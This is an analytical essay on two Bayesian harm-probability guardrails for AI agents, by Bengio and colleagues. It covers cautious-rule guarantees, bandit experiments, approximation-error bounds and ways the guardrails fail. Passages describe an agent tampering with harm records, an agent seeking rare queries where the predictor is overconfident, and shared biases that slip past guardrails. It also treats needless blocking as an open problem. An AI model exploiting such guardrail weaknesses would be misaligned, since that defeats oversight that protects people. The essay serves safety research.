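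Two recent proposals for AI guardrails use estimated probabilities of harm. One deals with uncertainty about which theory of the world is true and assumes exact calculations. The other deals with inexact calculations and uses the exact result as its standard.

### A cautious rule for an unknown true theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start from a list of theories. Each theory is a complete probability model of the observations and gives a probability that a proposed action does harm. Each theory's prior weight is updated to a posterior weight according to how well the theory predicted the data. The obvious guardrail averages the theories' harm probabilities by posterior weight and compares the average with a cutoff. It can allow a dangerous action if the true theory still has little weight.

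Their first cautious rule picks the theory for which posterior weight times harm probability is largest, and rejects the action if that theory's harm probability exceeds the cutoff. Write w(τ) for the weight of theory τ and h(τ) for its harm probability. Let τ* be the true theory and τ̃ the one that the rule picks. If the true theory has the largest weight, then

w(τ*) h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ̃) h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ*) h(τ*),

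and so h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*). The probability that the rule uses is at least the true one, which rules out missed harms. With independent observations from one fixed distribution, a theorem by Doob ensures that the true theory eventually has the largest weight and keeps it. But the result does not specify how many observations this takes.

The second rule drops the assumption of independent observations, which an agent that learns as it acts would violate. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a share λ of the total weight of itself and all heavier theories. It rejects the action if any theory that it kept has a harm probability above the cutoff. (The paper calls this share α, which is the margin exponent here.)

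To see how the rules differ at a cutoff of 0.05, suppose four theories have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and harm probabilities of 0.01, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.5.

- The average is 0.041, so the obvious guardrail allows the action.
- The largest product, 0.016, belongs to the third theory, so the first cautious rule uses 0.2 and rejects the action.
- With λ = 0.1, the second cautious rule keeps only the first two theories and allows the action. With λ = 0.05, it also keeps the third and rejects it.

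If λ is smaller than p times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − p, the largest harm probability among the theories that the second rule keeps is at least the true harm probability, for every action and at every time. When the data come from the true theory, the reciprocal of that theory's weight never rises in expectation. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/p is therefore at most p. So with probability at least 1 − p, the true theory's weight never falls below p times its prior weight, which is more than λ. Since the weights never sum to more than 1, the rule then never drops the true theory.

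Both guarantees protect against missed harms but put no limit on needless blocks. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems. In the running example, a rule that overestimates every probability by 0.01 reduces expected harms to 8,000 per million, with an excess risk of 500 units. A rule that overestimates every probability by 0.05 blocks everything, with an excess risk of 12,500 units.

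### The exploding bandit

The experiments use a game with ten possible actions. Each action has ten binary features, and a hidden binary vector determines which features add to the reward. The reward is the number of matching features plus normal noise with variance 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is set at about the average reward of the best action so that the agent's goal conflicts with safety. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps, and each setting ran for 10,000 episodes.

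There are 1,024 possible hidden vectors, and the agent starts with equal weight on each. For a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, λ must therefore be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. A rule with a λ this small keeps almost every vector that the data have not clearly ruled out.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compared both cautious rules with the averaging guardrail and with a "cheating" one that knows the hidden vector.

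- The cheating guardrail had almost no explosions at low cutoffs but many at a cutoff of 0.1. If every action had a 10% chance of exploding, an episode of 25 steps would end in an explosion 93% of the time.
- The averaging guardrail had no explosions at low cutoffs and frequent ones at higher cutoffs, and it generally earned less than the cheating one.
- The second cautious rule rejected almost everything when λ was near 0, so it had few explosions and little reward. With λ near 1 it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. In between, it behaved much like the averaging guardrail.
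- The first cautious rule was about as conservative as the second with a small λ, although the game violates its assumption of independent data.

In this game, the program draws the hidden vector from the same distribution that the agent uses as its prior. The average that the averaging guardrail uses is therefore exactly η, the share of harmful outcomes among all episodes with the same history and action, so this guardrail is the Bayes rule for a single decision. The cautious rules have some excess risk but lead to fewer harms.

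Separately, the cheating guardrail's cutoff of 0.1 limits the risk of each action but allows a 93% risk over 25 actions. Even at a cutoff of 0.01, the risk over 25 actions can reach 22%.

### If the true theory is not on the list

Both guarantees require the true theory to have positive prior weight. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft note posted online, objects that checking this amounts to checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was meant to provide. According to the note, the bound has no approximate version that applies when the requirement fails.

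Bengio, Cohen and colleagues have a partial answer for independent data. If the true theory is not on the list, the posterior weight concentrates on the listed theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, the divergence that also defines excess log loss. But the theory that is closest overall may be wrong about actions near the cutoff, and the weight may never settle on one theory. In their example, the data come from a fair coin and the two listed theories are biased equally in opposite directions, so each theory holds almost all the weight infinitely often.

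The same thing can happen to a guardrail. Suppose an action does harm 6% of the time, and the only two theories give rates of 4% and about 8.5%, which are equally far from 6% in relative entropy. Whenever the 4% theory holds nearly all the weight, every one of these rules allows the action at a cutoff of 0.05, and more data doesn't stop the weight from alternating between the two theories.

We can meet the requirement by including every computer program as a theory and halving the weight for each extra bit of length. This makes the requirement plausible, but the guarantee then needs a very cautious guardrail. If the shortest correct program has 1,000 bits, its prior weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and λ has to be smaller still. The rule then keeps almost any theory that the data haven't made extremely improbable, and some of these will predict harm from nearly every action. The objection therefore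 applies more strongly to the guardrail's usefulness than to its validity.

The labels can also be wrong. A theory that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when someone records harm fit the data equally well as long as the records are right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out that the two theories' weights then keep their original ratio, so the data can't raise the first theory's weight relative to the second's. With a small enough λ, the second cautious rule is likely to keep both theories, and if the first counts tampering with the records as harm, the rule can block a first attempt at tampering. An averaging guardrail lacks this protection. If the records miss a tenth of all harms in the running example and the estimates match the records, the guardrail allows every action with η up to 0.056. The excess risk is 154 units per million, and expected harms rise to about 15,400.

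All these results assume exact posterior weights, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues leave the effect of approximation errors open. Such errors matter a lot for the second rule. In the bandit game, its guarantee requires distinguishing weights of 0.00005 from smaller ones, so a neural network with an error of 0.0001 could drop the true theory from the list. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is optimistic that such errors will shrink as computing power grows, even without unlimited data. However, even an exactly computed posterior can be far from the truth when data are scarce.

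### Training a predictor towards the posterior

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), from the AI safety organisation LawZero and other institutions, address the approximation problem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They describe a neural network that estimates the probability of any statement given any other. The network is meant to approximate the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset, in which each record is marked as either a fact or someone's claim. Training must never reward the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. The aim is a predictor that can forecast agents' behaviour without having goals of its own.

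Under Requirement 3.34 of the paper, the training loss is zero if the predictor equals the posterior on every query, and positive otherwise. A predictor with zero loss is therefore correct, but the requirement does not limit wrong decisions at any positive loss, because it does not specify how fast the loss rises as the predictor moves away from the posterior. For example, a loss that meets the requirement still meets it after being divided by a billion.

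The paper also requires training to give some minimum weight to queries about harm. Suppose the loss is the average excess log loss, 1% of the weight is on such queries, and the total loss is 0.0001 nats. The excess log loss on those queries can then be as high as 0.01 nats. In the running example, about 0.0101 nats is enough to move every estimate to the cutoff or just past it on the wrong side. A predictor with a nearly perfect average loss could therefore get almost every guardrail decision wrong.

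Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore add Assumption 4.13. It states that the share of deployment queries on which the predictor differs from the posterior by more than a certain amount goes to zero with training, and that this amount goes to zero as well. Call the amount e and the share q. This is the case of mostly small errors with rare large ones, for which a bound was given earlier. If the posterior's harm probabilities satisfy a margin condition at the cutoff, the excess risk relative to the posterior is at most

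C₀e^(1+α) + q · max(c, 1 − c).

With the running example's cutoff, α and C₀, and e = 0.005, the two terms are equal when q is 0.00053, or about one query in 1,900. The assumption implies that both terms eventually go to zero, but not how quickly, so it gives no value for either term after any particular amount of training.

This bound treats the posterior as the truth. To measure excess risk against the true η, we also need the distance between the posterior and η. Suppose that this distance is at most b except on a share q′ of the queries. The two errors add up, and the bound becomes

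C₀(e + b)^(1+α) + (q + q′) · max(c, 1 − c),

where C₀ and α now describe the true probabilities. With e = 0.001, b = 0.01 and no exceptions, this is 0.0024. Perfect training would reduce e to zero and the bound to 0.0020. Beyond this point only better data or a better prior can help. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards.

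The assumption implies a result called epistemic caution (Proposition 4.14). For any level ρ, it becomes vanishingly rare for the predictor to put a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior puts it above ρ, and the same holds at the other end of the scale. The proof takes one line, because any such case involves an error of more than ρ/2. With ρ = 0.05, the result covers a missed harm only if the estimate is below 0.025. A predictor that underestimates every probability by 0.005 has no failures at this level, but using it adds 2,625 harms per million actions.

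The authors also warn in Remark 4.15 that the guarantee concerns a distribution of queries, so any fixed predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries after finite training. An agent searching for an action that passes would be most likely to find those queries. For decisions near a cutoff, the authors recommend a safety margin based on the size of the approximation error.

### The guardrail and the safety bound

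The guardrail in this proposal compares the probability of a harmful event if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, by at least a set threshold, the guardrail withholds it. This is still a plug-in threshold rule, but small errors in a probability can be large errors in its log-odds.

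If an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.0001 to 0.001, the log-odds increase by 2.3. A predictor with errors of at most 0.001 could estimate both probabilities as 0.0001 and miss the increase. An error of that size is negligible at a cutoff of 0.05 but can hide a tenfold increase in a rare harm. The bounds apply to this guardrail only if e measures the error in the log-odds difference.

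The main safety theorem concerns a different question, which is how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a chosen limit, compared with withholding every answer. They judge this increase by the posterior. The theorem bounds the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor, at any step of training, by a product of two numbers:

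- the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised predictors with about the same loss;
- the largest factor by which training increases that share.

The proof sorts predictors into narrow bands of loss, applies both limits within each band and adds up the results. The substantive claim is that both numbers are small. The paper argues that a serious harm requires many mistakes that fit together. Its example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical exchanges per user. If each of the 10,000 exchanges independently had a 1% chance of a mistake in the dangerous direction, the probability of all of them going wrong would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 1% is only illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

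Errors with a common cause weaken this argument. Suppose a predictor's estimates are all about 9% too low, so that it rates an action with η = 0.055 at 0.05. In the running example, this adds only about 0.00023 nats of log loss and changes the same decisions as an underestimate of 0.005 everywhere. Suppose also that the harmful event is more than 14,000 harms in a million proposed actions. Under the Bayes rule, the expected number of harms is 12,500, with a standard deviation of about 110 if the actions are independent, so the event practically never happens. With the low estimates, the expected number is 15,125 and the event is practically certain. The shared bias causes 50,000 mistakes in the same direction without any plan or goal.

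The paper excludes harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers a shared bias, which produces honest mistakes that point the same way. The authors argue that widespread errors usually put a predictor in a different band of loss, but in this example the band is close to zero. They concede in their appendix that dangerous predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalises and that many predictors share.

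As a fallback, the appendix gives a simpler result that doesn't need the theorem. With enough training, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the guarded predictor approaches the guarded posterior, and the system is as safe as the posterior would be. The step from the predictor to the guarded predictor holds if no appreciable share of cases lies exactly at the threshold. Otherwise, an arbitrarily small error can change many decisions. Suppose the cutoff is 0.05, the guardrail blocks actions exactly at the cutoff, as this paper's rule does, and half of all actions have a posterior harm probability of exactly 0.05. The posterior then blocks these actions, but a predictor that is even slightly too low allows them all. This adds 25,000 harms per million actions but no excess risk.

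The fallback also assumes that the guarded posterior is safe over a whole deployment. The authors note that checking each answer does not guarantee this, since many acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. If the increases in log-odds add, 100 answers that each raise the odds of harm by 1% together multiply those odds by 2.7. The bandit game has the same problem when each action has a 10% risk.

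| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The first cautious rule's harm probability is at least the true one after enough independent data | proved, if the true theory has positive prior weight and the posterior is exact |
| The second cautious rule's harm probability is at least the true one at all times, with probability 1 − p | proved, if λ is also small enough |
| The posterior is the unique optimum of training | a requirement on the design |
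| The predictor gets close to the posterior on nearly all deployment queries | assumed |
| Confident errors become vanishingly rare | proved from the previous assumption |
| Training increases the share of dangerous predictors by at most a fixed factor | assumed |
| That factor and the initial share are small | argued informally |
| The bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor | proved from the assumed limit on the factor |
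| The posterior behind the guardrail is safe over a whole deployment | assumed |

### Objections to the predictor and the replies

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues answer several objections, three of which concern errors in the harm estimate. The first is that the predictor will always be an approximation, because exact Bayesian inference is intractable and data are finite. They reply that approximation errors show up as higher loss or as uncertainty, that neither gives the predictor a reason to steer the world, and that the guardrail should withhold answers when uncertainty is large. This reply addresses hidden goals better than wrong decisions. The 9% underestimate raises the loss by 0.00023 nats, which a developer who doesn't know the lowest possible loss could easily overlook.

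A second objection is that most training data outside mathematics and science record what people said, while the guardrail needs predictions about facts, such as whether an action will do harm. The predictor might have little practice with such questions. The paper responds that training on people's claims also requires estimating whether those claims are true, and that true claims explain many independent records at once. It presents this as a premise that needs empirical testing. If the premise fails, the errors will concentrate on the harm queries, where an average over all queries is least likely to reveal them.

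The third is that a capable model may have knowledge that its answers do not reveal, the problem called eliciting latent knowledge. The design requires the predictor's intermediate reasoning to consist of explicit statements, each with a probability that feeds into the final answer. A plausible but false explanation would then conflict with other probabilities and raise the loss. The paper acknowledges that beliefs without a verbal form could escape this check and that the problem is not fully solved.

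### Measuring a harm classifier

To calculate the bounds for an actual guardrail, an operator needs the margin exponent α and constant C₀ at the cutoff, the size e of ordinary errors, and the share q of larger ones. Neither proposal gives any of these values for a trained harm classifier. The bandit experiments compute the posterior exactly, so they contain no approximation error, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues list empirical tests of epistemic caution as future work. They also suggest an explicit estimator of the predictor's error in assessing deployment risk, which could be used to adjust the guardrail's threshold.

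The closest thing to such a measurement is a test of the second cautious rule in the bandit game. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues let an agent choose actions at random, with no guardrail or explosions, and counted how often the rule's harm estimate was at least as high as the true probability. The theory guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024λ, which is negative once λ exceeds about 0.001. For larger λ, the observed frequency was far above this guarantee. But among actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the rule with a large λ usually underestimated the harm, and the high overall frequency came from less dangerous actions. A calibration score averaged over all actions can mislead an operator in the same way.

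A bias shared by all the estimates is the easiest error to find. In the running example, where estimates are 9% too low, the allowed actions have an average estimate of 0.025 and a harm rate of 0.0275. The difference exceeds two standard errors after about 17,000 allowed actions with known outcomes. If the operator checks only the actions with estimates between 0.045 and 0.05, where the wrong decisions are, about 8,800 outcomes are enough, but collecting them takes about 160,000 proposed actions. These counts assume that the operator learns about every harm. Blocked actions yield no outcomes, so an overestimate that causes needless blocks can go unnoticed unless the operator lets some of those actions through or tests them in a sandbox.
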